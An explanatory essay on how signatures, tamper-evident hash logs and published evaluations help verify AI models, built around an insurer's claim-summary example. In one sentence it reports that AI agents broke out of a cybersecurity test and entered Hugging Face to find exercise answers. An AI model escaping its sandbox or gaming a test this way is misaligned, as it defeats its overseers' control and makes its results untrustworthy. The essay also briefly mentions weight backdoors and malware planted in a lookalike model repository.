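# Signed Weights, Interaction Logs and Published Evaluations as Grounds for Trusting AI Systems

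## What is there to trust besides the answer itself?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and calculates a text response using numbers learned in training. Companies use such models to read, sort and summarise documents. The person who receives the result usually sees a few paragraphs and nothing about where they came from. Three kinds of record can supply some of the missing information. Publishers can sign a model's files, operators can keep logs that reveal later changes, and testers can publish a model's test results. All of these are artefacts, meaning fixed digital objects that someone can store and check.

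### A claim letter

An insurer, for example, might receive a four-page letter about a burst pipe. Its software sends the letter to a language model run by another company and gets back a one-paragraph summary. The summary leaves out the policyholder's statement, on page three, that mould is spreading and a child in the house has asthma. A claims handler reads the summary and puts the repair in the ordinary queue.

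Although the letter is invented, insurers do use AI this way. According to iTnews' *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division*, Hollard's Australian business is trying out a tool that condenses an entire claim into a paragraph. Aviva (2025) announced a tool for life insurance that summarises doctors' reports, some more than 90 pages long. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage (*Generative AI Market Survey*, 2026). Insurers also reported relying heavily on outside suppliers, and they cited inaccurate output as a risk more often than any other.

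An insurer in this position might want to know four things:

- Which model wrote the summary? The insurer chose and pays for a particular one, and the provider (the organisation that runs the model and answers requests to it) could be running something cheaper.
- Is the record of the exchange intact? If the policyholder sues in two years, both sides will need the letter as the insurer sent it and the summary as it came back.
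- How well does the model do on claim letters in general?
- Is this summary right?

Signatures help identify which model was used, logs help show whether the record is intact, and evaluations help show how well the model performs in general. None of them establishes whether a particular summary of a letter is right, because that depends on what the letter says.

### Weights, inference and where the model runs

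Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. A toy model that flags water-damage claims might have three: 2.0 for each "leak" in a letter, 1.5 for each "ceiling" and −3.0 for each "fire". A letter that contains "leak" twice and "ceiling" once scores 5.5. Calculating this score for a new letter is called inference.

A language model does far more arithmetic of this kind, often with billions of weights. Each calculation gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. After "water damage to the", it might give 0.6 to "kitchen" and 0.3 to "ceiling". The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The pick is often partly random, so the same weights can produce two different summaries of the same letter.

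An AI system's output depends on its configuration and inference code as well as its weights, so *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), a proposed format for listing the components of such systems, treats the three as separate items to sign.

With a downloadable model, the insurer copies the weight files to its own machines and runs them there. With a hosted model, it sends the letter to the provider and gets text back, so it has no file to check. *Forty Questions* (2026), a paper on identifying models from outside, states that the caller of a hosted model sees neither the weights nor how the provider serves them.

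### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns input of any length into 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Likewise, changing one weight among the billions in a weight file produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. Nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

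An insurer that knows the right hash can tell whether its download matches. But it needs a reliable source for that hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it.

A digital signature deals with this by using a secret that the attacker lacks. The publisher makes two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. A toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The publisher raises 4 to the seventh power (16,384), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The insurer cubes 16 (4,096), divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the file it downloaded. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the two would not match. With numbers this small, anyone could work out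 the secret key from the public one. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, which makes that calculation impractical.

Publishers can sign claims about a model as well as its files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, divides these claims into three kinds: that the model has a certain hash, that it came from a certain process and inputs, or that it has some property, such as a score on a named test. For a model made of many files, the hash claim covers a manifest, which is a signed list of all their hashes. The mathematics of signing is the same for all three kinds and doesn't make a claim true, so a company can put a valid signature on an invented test score.

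A signature gives the insurer a name to hold responsible. CoSAI proposes that users decide whom they trust before they check anything, and trust a signer less once one of its claims turns out to be false. That seems sensible, but it depends on somebody finding the false claim. The coalition also states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

### Why the text does not authenticate its source

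Without such records, the insurer has only the summary to judge by, and different models often write the same thing. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 one-word requests to 105 models, eight times each. Asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. "Oak" led just as strongly when Parikh dropped the one-word limit, so the limit does not explain the agreement.

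Business software often asks for answers about this short. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, built a system that reads insurance documents and fills in fields from fixed lists. Claim severity, for instance, must be minor, moderate, major or catastrophic. Suppose the insurer thinks it equally likely that model A or model B filled in that field. The answer should shift those odds by the ratio

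P(answer | A) / P(answer | B).

If both models would return "moderate" for this letter nine times in ten, the ratio is 1 and the answer doesn't help the insurer tell which model produced it.

A full paragraph carries more information than a short answer, because two models will rarely choose the same hundred words. Many short answers together can also identify a model quite well. *Forty Questions* matched 92 of 96 services to the model they claimed to offer and found one substitution. But identifying a service from its usual answers doesn't authenticate a particular paragraph, because another model or a person can produce exactly the same text.

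### Asking the model its name

The obvious shortcut for identifying a model is to ask it. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each and sorted the 250 replies by hand.

| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Exact model | 8.0% |
| Right generation or series only | 12.8% |
| Right vendor or family only | 43.6% |
| Wrong model, same vendor | 10.4% |
| Another vendor | 25.2% |

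The vague replies are true but of little use to an insurer that is paying for the more expensive of two models from one company. Repeating the question doesn't help much either, because some models give the same wrong name every time. All ten replies from DeepSeek-V4-Flash named gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and all ten from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 named GPT-5. Only two of the 25 models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3, gave their exact name every time.

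How often models misidentify themselves depends heavily on which models are tested and how errors are counted. A larger study, *who do llms self identify as*, asked 190 models short identity questions in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all replies were wrong, and the median model erred in under 1% of its replies. The study counted a reply as wrong only if it named a different model family. The closest figure from Yan and colleagues is the 25.2% of replies that named another vendor, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave 20 of those 63 replies. A few consistently wrong models may therefore explain much of the gap between the two studies. Most models probably give the right family name when asked directly.

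For at least Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, it seems unlikely that the wrong names come mainly from providers secretly running other models. The larger sweep found that each model's error rate was about the same through Anthropic's own service as through Amazon's. The sweep's write-up instead suggests training as the cause, because the text that models learn from is full of assistants calling themselves ChatGPT, and some developers train their models on other models' output. Language also matters, since Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when asked in Chinese.

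Models can misidentify themselves much more often when asked indirectly. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid the identity question inside stories, puzzles and pictures. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. Krishna and Jain assumed that models would do adequately when asked directly, but Yan and colleagues' results contradict this for several models.

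Even a correct name is poor evidence, because a model's reply about itself comes out of the same calculation as the rest of its text. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, an earlier sweep, includes this reply from Kimi K2.5, which often answered as Claude: "I can't actually inspect my own source code or weights to verify my identity." The provider can also control the reply. Many services insert hidden instructions before the user's text, and these can supply or mask a name, so both sweeps excluded services that did this. A provider that bills for an expensive model but runs a cheap one need only add a line telling the cheap model what to call itself. The self-report is therefore weakest as a check on the provider, the party the insurer has most reason to check.

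### Whether this summary is right

Suppose the provider is running the model it named, the log is intact, and a careful evaluation found no serious error in 96% of the model's claim summaries. The summary could still have left out the child with asthma. If new letters resemble the test letters, the insurer can expect about 40 bad summaries in every thousand, but can't tell from the success rate which ones they are. The rate helps the insurer judge the risk of an error before anyone checks, but someone has to compare this summary with the letter to find out whether it is accurate.

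Omissions make this harder, because a reader who sees only the summary has no sign that anything is missing. They can also be more common than hallucinations, meaning invented content. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions in medical summaries, cites a study by Kahl and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The balance varies between systems. In another study the paper cites, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Hollard's pilot was closer to the first study. Its claims manager told the conference covered by iTnews that testing had found no invented content, but that the tool had in some cases missed a customer's potential vulnerabilities because it failed to pick up on sentiment.

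Human review helps only as far as the reviewer goes back to the source. Aviva says its underwriters review the summaries and make the final decision. An underwriter can spot a contradiction in a summary, but would have to open the doctor's report to find a missing diagnosis.

Automatic checks have a similar gap. Lieberthal and colleagues built a system that requires the model to cite evidence for every field, attaches confidence scores and tests whether the amounts are consistent. Two clinicians reviewed its output on synthetic claims and rated its accuracy at 4 out of 5 or better in every category of variable. The team still warns that these safeguards cannot fully prevent "coherent-but-incorrect extractions", where the model misreads a document and fills in every field to match the misreading.

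### Which record addresses which threat

In the table, "partly" means the record helps only under a further condition. For example, an insurer can use a signature to detect a substituted model if it runs the files itself, but not if it only receives text from a provider.

| Threat | Signature | Log | Evaluation record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file | yes | partly | no |
| Impersonated publisher | yes | partly | no |
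| Substituted model | partly | no | no |
| Rewritten record | partly | yes | no |
| Selectively reported score | no | partly | partly |
| Wrong answer | no | no | no |

"Altered file" here means a file that someone changed after the publisher signed it. The signature will still be valid if the weights already contained a backdoor, which is behaviour planted to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

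## What does a signature on model weights prove?

An insurer that runs a downloaded model has the model's files, so it can check them before use. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a signing format for such checks called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). A successful OMS check shows that the insurer's files are the same ones that were signed with a particular key. The insurer still has to work out whether the right people controlled that key.

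### How signing and verification work

A model is usually a folder of files. Besides the weights, it contains a configuration file that describes the model's structure and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model works with. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could pair new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. OMS therefore signs the folder as a unit. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI describe the steps:

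1. The publisher's software computes the hash of every file. It can hash portions of a very large file separately, so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It wraps the manifest in a statement that follows in-toto, a standard for recording how someone produced a piece of software.
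4. It signs the statement and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

The insurer's software first checks the signature on the manifest. Then it hashes the files on the insurer's own disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. The check succeeds only if every hash matches. CoSAI recommends doing this just before loading the model into memory, which leaves little time for anyone to alter the files in between.

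Publishers can sign with a secret key that they keep for years, but anyone who steals the key can sign with it too. Sigstore is an open-source signing system, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends replacing the stored key with a login. The publisher's software makes a fresh pair of keys and logs in, for instance with a company email account. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that account. The software then signs the model and deletes the secret key. The certificate expires after about ten minutes, so the insurer also needs a timestamp or an entry in a transparency log (an append-only public record) as evidence that the publisher signed within that time.

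### One changed byte, and an honest copy

Suppose a toy model has three files, each containing a single character. The hashes below are real SHA-256 values, cut to eight characters.

| File | Signed content | Hash in manifest | Content on disk | Hash on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 1 | 6b86b273 | 1 | 6b86b273 |
| Tokenizer | 2 | d4735e3a | 2 | d4735e3a |
| Weights | 3 | 4e074085 | 5 | ef2d127d |

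Someone has changed one byte of the weights from 3 to 5, so the check fails on that file. The attacker could put the changed file's hash, ef2d127d, into the manifest. All three hashes would then match, but the signature would be invalid because the publisher signed the old manifest. The attacker could sign the new manifest, but without the publisher's key, only under another name.

A change made in good faith also fails the check. Quantisation, for example, stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Rounding the weights of the toy water-damage model to whole numbers turns 1.5 into 2, and the letter that scored 5.5 now scores 6. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a real model with 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to 4. The smaller file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it, and the insurer gets the same error as it would if someone had sabotaged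 the model.

The firm that quantised the model can sign the new files itself and add a claim that it made them from the original. The insurer then has to trust that firm as well as the publisher. The insurer can avoid relying on the firm by downloading the signed original and quantising it in-house.

### What a successful check proves

If the check succeeds, the insurer's files are byte for byte the ones in the signed manifest, and the signer had the secret key or, with Sigstore, could log in to the named account at the time of signing.

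Many companies check a file only by recording its hash when they first download it and comparing against that hash later. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that this shows whether the bytes have changed since the download, but not whether they were the right bytes to begin with. A signature can show whether they were, if the insurer knows whose signature to expect.

A signature can show that nobody altered a model after the publisher signed it, which would help a publisher whose model someone else sabotaged. But if the model was already faulty when the publisher signed it, the same signature is evidence against the publisher. CoSAI therefore seems wrong to say that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability when a model fails.

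### Stolen keys and logins

Anyone who steals the publisher's key can make signatures that pass every check. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes the same point about keys that attackers extract from secure hardware.

Attackers can also take over the system that does the signing. Many software projects have an automated system that builds and publishes each release. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first malicious releases came out of the project's own release system, with valid signed statements of where they came from. Those statements were true, because the release system had produced the files. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those files had no such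 statements. The signed statements therefore helped investigators tell the two batches apart, though they had not stopped the attack.

Sigstore has no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who gets into the publisher's account can still sign. Sigstore records signatures in its public log so that publishers can spot any they didn't make, but this only works if somebody is watching the log.

A recent bug made a stolen login far more damaging. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes how an attacker with a single stolen login token could have kept forging signatures indefinitely. Sigstore supports a scheme called Ed25519, in which a verifier accepts the signature (R, S) if

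S × B = R + h × A.

Here A is the public key, B is a fixed public value and h is a number that depends on the message. A, B and R are points on a curve, but for this purpose they behave much like ordinary numbers. Sigstore accepted a public key that acts like zero. When A is zero, h no longer affects the equation, so setting R and S to zero satisfies it for every message. The expiry date didn't prevent forgery either, because a Sigstore timestamp covers the signature, and this signature never changes. One timestamp from the first ten minutes would therefore work for every later forgery.

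Chainguard, a software security company, reported the bug on November 22, 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day. The libraries they fixed include Sigstore's Python library, which the OMS signing tool uses, so anyone who verifies models with that tool should update.

### Lookalike publishers and missing signatures

The insurer has to tell its software which signer to expect. If the software accepts any valid signature, an impostor can sign a model under their own name and pass the check. IBM tells users who are checking a signed Granite model to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. The login service matters because a different one might confirm the same address.

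People sometimes download impostor models. In spring 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, as openai/privacy-filter on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Someone then posted Open-OSS/privacy-filter with almost the same description and a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the copy reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers may have inflated that number to make the copy look trustworthy.

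The malware was in the loading script, so a valid signature on the weights alone would not have revealed it. An OMS manifest can also cover the script, but the attackers could have produced a valid signature by signing the whole folder themselves. Only a user who knew that OpenAI signed the release, and expected its signature, would have had reason to stop.

Attackers can also leave the signature out. OMS keeps it in a separate file, so anyone can copy a signed model, alter it and post it without that file. As long as most models come unsigned, a missing signature is a warning only if the insurer knows that the publisher signs its models.

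### How long hashing takes

Hashing a model means reading every byte of it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports hashing times for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and takes up 8.6 gigabytes. An ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, also estimate that hashing 100 gigabytes with SHA-256 takes several minutes. Their estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each implies a shorter time: 18 to 36 seconds per model, or about a minute for 100 gigabytes.

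Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in large models, can speed up hashing. A standard hash function works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi instead cut the model into 8-kilobyte blocks, hashed many blocks at once on a GPU and combined the results in pairs until one hash remained. On their main test machine, the fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor, with the biggest gain for SHA3. For SHA-256, the speedup was at most 52 times on any GPU they tried, because modern processors have built-in instructions for that function. GPT2-XL was the largest model they tested, and many current models are more than a hundred times bigger.

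Spoczynski and Melara expect to get below a millisecond per gigabyte on a GPU. That estimate can only apply to data already in the GPU's memory. They give the transfer rate from main memory as 32 gigabytes a second, so moving a 100-gigabyte model there takes about three seconds.

For an insurer that loads one model each morning, even five minutes is a short delay. The delay matters more to a company that starts hundreds of copies a day, or rechecks its models before each use in case an employee has tampered with them. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

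### Who signs models in late 2026

NVIDIA seems to have gone furthest in signing its models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. To check a model, users download it with its signature, fetch NVIDIA's public certificate and run the open-source OMS tool. The certificate also comes from NVIDIA's servers, so an attacker who took over the catalogue might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate. An insurer that had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

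The article's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained and NVIDIA signed. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. It doesn't show that they match what Meta released, so the insurer has to trust NVIDIA on that or find a signature from Meta.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more convenient method, tried on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype, the site signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. It's unclear whether this has become a standard feature. Uploaders don't have to do anything extra, which should help adoption, but the method gives up part of the benefit of signing. CoSAI argues that signatures remove the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model, which is true when the publisher signs before uploading. If the site both confirms the uploader's identity and makes the signature,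 someone who controls the site could sign altered files in the uploader's name.

IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but still labels the feature experimental.

Hugging Face and the main developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) don't appear to have announced a policy like NVIDIA's. Meta's engineers helped with OMS, but that doesn't show Meta signs its models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models and that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. This could change, since NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

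The lack of signatures matters because attackers get into these sites. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their exercises. At Fireworks, a company that runs and trains models for customers, intruders viewed some customers' unfinished weights. Clubic doesn't report that anyone altered a model in either case. If someone had, a publisher's signature made before uploading would have let users detect the change.

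### Signed claims about how a model was made

A publisher can also sign a claim about how it made a model, and users decide which signers to trust. CoSAI calls this approach the claimant model.

These claims can form a chain. Suppose a developer signs a general-purpose model. A second firm trains it further on insurance letters and signs a claim containing the hashes of the original model, the training data it used and the resulting model. A third firm quantises that result and signs its own claim. An insurer that downloads the quantised model can follow the hashes back to the original developer.

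A firm in the chain could still lie about its own step. The second firm might list one set of letters and secretly train on another set too. The hash of the listed letters would be correct, and nothing in the chain would reveal the rest. CoSAI warns that an insider could also alter a model between training and publication, and it recommends signing at both points.

Several projects collect these claims. Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, tracks a model through the stages of its development. Spoczynski and Melara connected their hashing code to it so that each stage can check the files it receives. An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its datasets, base model and software. One example is TAIBOM, the format that signs weights, code and configuration separately. OpenSSF plans to generate such lists automatically.

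Automatically generated records can be wrong even when no one is lying. NVIDIA has a tool that reads a model's code and documentation and writes a description of the model in a format compatible with CycloneDX, a standard for bills of materials. According to an AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's tests, the tool was 76% accurate on other companies' models, and its accuracy fell to 28% when it had no existing documentation to draw on.

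### Why retraining can't settle the matter

A sceptic can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. The same test would be valuable for models, but it rarely works because developers of open-weight models usually don't disclose their training data, and repeating the training of a large model would be very expensive.

Even someone with the data and the money to retrain the model would almost certainly get different weights. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A developer can record and repeat those random choices, but rounding errors are harder to control because they depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 and 0.4, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, and the same happens with the second 0.4. If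 it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds to 1001. GPUs add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the hardware and between runs. Each small difference feeds into the next training step.

The hashes would therefore almost certainly differ even if the developer's claim were true, so a mismatch is almost no evidence against it. Spoczynski and Melara list randomness, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimisation among the reasons training is harder to reproduce than a software build.

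### Inferring lineage from the weights

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool from April 2026, checks the models themselves for signs of shared origin. It can compare two models with each other or one model against 150 reference fingerprints.

The tool first compares the models' configurations. If those don't settle the question, it compares the weights in five ways. One uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each word or piece of a word. Training places some of these lists close together and others far apart, so "leak" might end up close to "pipe" and far from "fire". Further training changes the numbers but largely preserves this pattern, while a model trained from scratch develops its own. The other four ways compare the sizes of the embeddings, small layers that barely change in later training, the overall strength of each layer, and a sample of the weights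 themselves. The tool combines the results into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a match.

According to Clubic's *Cisco dévoile un « test ADN » pour modèles d'IA*, the tool was right on 96.4% of 111 pairs. All four errors were related pairs that it missed after drastic changes, such as cutting a model from 12 layers to 4, so it raised no false alarms. But the test was small. If half the pairs were unrelated, no false alarms among 55 pairs would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. Even a 1% rate would produce one or two false matches, on average, each time someone compared an unrelated model with all 150 references.

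The tool's first stage may also misclassify some models. Help Net Security reports that it classes two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. But under Cisco's published definition of provenance, two models are related only if a chain of derivation connects their weights, and a shared architecture doesn't count. Cisco gives the example of Llama 2 and Open LLaMA, which have the same architecture and tokenizer but were trained separately. If the first stage works as Help Net Security describes, it would wrongly class them as related.

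Cisco's definition also includes distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's outputs. The new model may not contain any of the older model's weights, so a tool that compares weights will probably miss many of these cases.

When the evidence is unclear, Cisco labels two models unrelated. It reasons that a false match can lead to a wrongful accusation of copying, while other checks can catch a missed match. That makes sense for licence disputes. A security team that wants to know whether its model inherited a known flaw may prefer the opposite default, because a missed match leaves the flaw in place, while a false match means some extra work.

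The tool is most useful to the insurer when a signature can't help. It could show that an unsigned, quantised model was probably derived from the one named on the label. It couldn't show that nobody had tampered with the model, because a copy with a few altered weights would still appear to be derived from the original.

### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that companies should find out where a model came from before testing how it behaves. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced their joint guidance on October 16, and Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the guidance's central claim: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." The guidance recommends using signatures to confirm that a file matches the one originally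 published, and recording a model's integrity as an open risk if it has no signature.

Part of the argument is that someone may have retrained, merged or compressed an open-weight model before a company downloads it. According to the guidance, such changes can weaken a model's safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. An insurer that tested an altered model only on claim letters might find nothing wrong.

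Knowing where the weights came from also makes other people's tests more useful. If a developer publishes safety results for a particular set of files, the insurer can rely on those results only if it has the same files. Otherwise it has to run its own tests, which are likely to be less thorough.

The guidance seems right about the order, but two things limit what a company gains from following it. The insurer still has to test the model's behaviour, even if the model is signed. The guidance also depends on publishers signing their models. If most don't, companies will record the same open risk for nearly every model they use, and the entry may soon become a formality. NVIDIA and Microsoft's follow-up in December 2026, a set of tools called Model Risk Bench, does little about this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the partners mainly contribute to evaluating models, refining them after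 training, and detecting and reducing risks.

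## How does a log reveal that it has been altered?

A signature doesn't protect a record from whoever holds the signing key. Suppose the provider keeps a signed log of its summaries, and the policyholder with the burst pipe sues two years later. The provider could replace the old summary with a better one and sign it, and the new signature would be valid. To detect the change, the insurer needs evidence that the entry used to be different.

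A tamper-evident log reveals alterations through hashes that depend on everything logged so far. Anyone who has kept an old hash can check whether the log is still consistent with it.

### A chain of hashes

The simplest such log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If X is the new entry and H is the hash function, then

new hash = H(previous hash, X).

This example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0, and a single number stands for each summary. In the altered log, the provider has changed entry 2 from 30 to 33.

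| Entry | Original log | Hash | Altered log | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 13 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 45 | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| 4 | 8 | 51 | 8 | 97 |

The change affects every hash from entry 2 onwards. A forger who edited the entry and kept the old hashes would fail the first check. But the provider runs the log, so it can recompute the affected hashes, and the altered log is then as consistent as the original.

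An insurer that had saved the hash 51 would notice the change, because the log now ends in 97. If it had saved only the first hash, it would see nothing wrong, since both versions start with 12. The operator can therefore rewrite everything after the last hash that an outsider holds without being detected.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed a chain of hashes held by outsiders. The aim was to let inventors prove when they had written something down, as they could with a bound lab notebook whose numbered pages are hard to replace. A time-stamping service would give each customer a signed certificate containing details of the previous customer's request. Anyone who doubted a certificate could ask the next customer for theirs, then the one after that. The only remaining way to cheat was to make a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious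 challenger". The scheme also needed at least some customers to keep their certificates.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses a different danger: an attacker who takes over the machine that holds the log. In outline, the machine uses a secret key to protect each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder finds only the current key and can't work backwards to earlier ones, so any change to entries written before the break-in is detectable. This protects an honest provider that gets hacked, but a provider that planned to cheat could keep a copy of the first key and use it to rewrite entries undetected.

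### A tree with eight entries

Hash chains are slow to check because, to show that an old entry leads to the latest hash, the operator has to supply data for every entry in between. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 thesis, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until a single hash, called the root, remains.

The tree below has eight entries and uses the same toy function, which multiplies the left number by 7, adds the right number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

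```
                  42
             /          \
         10                73
       /    \            /    \
     13      20         5      38
    /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
   12  30  45   8    21  60  3   17
```

The bottom row shows the entries themselves, but a real log would hash each one first. Before hashing, it would put one marker in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair of hashes. Without these markers, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

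Suppose the insurer has the root, 42, and wants to check that entry 3 is 45. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: 8, 13 and 73. The insurer works up the tree:

1. It combines 45 with 8 and gets 20.
2. It combines 13 with 20 and gets 10.
3. It combines 10 with 73 and gets 42, which matches the root.

If the operator claimed that entry 3 was 46, the same proof would lead to 91. The toy function has only 101 possible results, so a forger could quickly find other numbers that lead from 46 to 42, but this isn't feasible with SHA-256.

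The insurer may also want to check that the log has only grown since it last looked. Suppose it saved the root, 75, when there were six entries. The first four entries had the combined hash 10, and the next two had 5. The operator sends a consistency proof, again of three hashes: 10, 5 and 38. The insurer combines 10 with 5 and gets its saved root, 75. Then it combines 5 with 38 to get 73, and 10 with 73 to get the new root, 42. Both calculations use 10 and 5, which cover the first six entries, so those entries must be the same in both versions.

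### A billion entries

An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the number of entries doubles, so a log of about a billion entries (thirty doublings) needs a proof of about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) states that a consistency proof needs at most one more hash. With a hash chain of the same length, the operator would have to send an average of half a billion hashes, or about 16 gigabytes, to prove that an entry is included.

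Zhang (2026) built a Merkle tree log for the actions of AI agents in *Right to History* and reports inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes, as the formula predicts. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two designs for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a random event was in the log required about 800 megabytes with a chain and about 3 kilobytes with their tree. The tree's proofs are longer than the minimum partly because each one also includes a path to the newest entry.

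Crosby and Wallach also found a way to prove that a search result is complete. Suppose the insurer marks some entries as involving a vulnerable customer. The operator then marks every branch of the tree that has such an entry below it, and includes these marks in the hashes. When the insurer asks for all the marked entries, the operator must show that each branch it left out carries no mark. The same method lets an operator delete old entries and prove that it deleted nothing else, which could help a company that must erase personal data after a few years. The method depends on someone marking the entries correctly.

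Checking a log with a hash tree takes little computation, but an outsider still needs a copy of the tree's root. Zhang's log protects its entries from the AI agents whose actions it records, but someone with full control of the machine can stop the software, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang leaves defending against this to future work.

### Two versions of one log

An operator can also cheat by keeping two logs, which is called a split view. Suppose the provider shows the insurer the eight-entry log above, with 45 as entry 3, but shows a court-appointed expert a copy with 46 as entry 3 and a root of 91. Both readers get valid inclusion proofs and, as the two logs grow, valid consistency proofs. Neither can discover the fraud alone, because each proof covers only the version that reader has seen.

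The insurer and the expert can discover it by comparing their signed roots. Two roots for the same eight entries should be identical, but these are 42 and 91. If they had checked the log at different times, they would ask for a consistency proof between their roots, and the operator couldn't produce one.

*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a guide to building such logs, points out that an operator that shows readers two different versions of a log has to keep them separate forever, because each reader expects the next root to extend the last one. Sending a reader the wrong version even once would expose the deception. Since the operator signed the roots of both versions, its only excuse would be that someone had broken into its systems.

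Readers may not actually compare roots. The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. Like Sigstore's certificates, website certificates tie a public key to a name, and a careless or hacked certificate authority can give an impostor a certificate in a bank's name. If browsers accept only logged certificates, the bank can watch the logs for any in its name that it didn't request.

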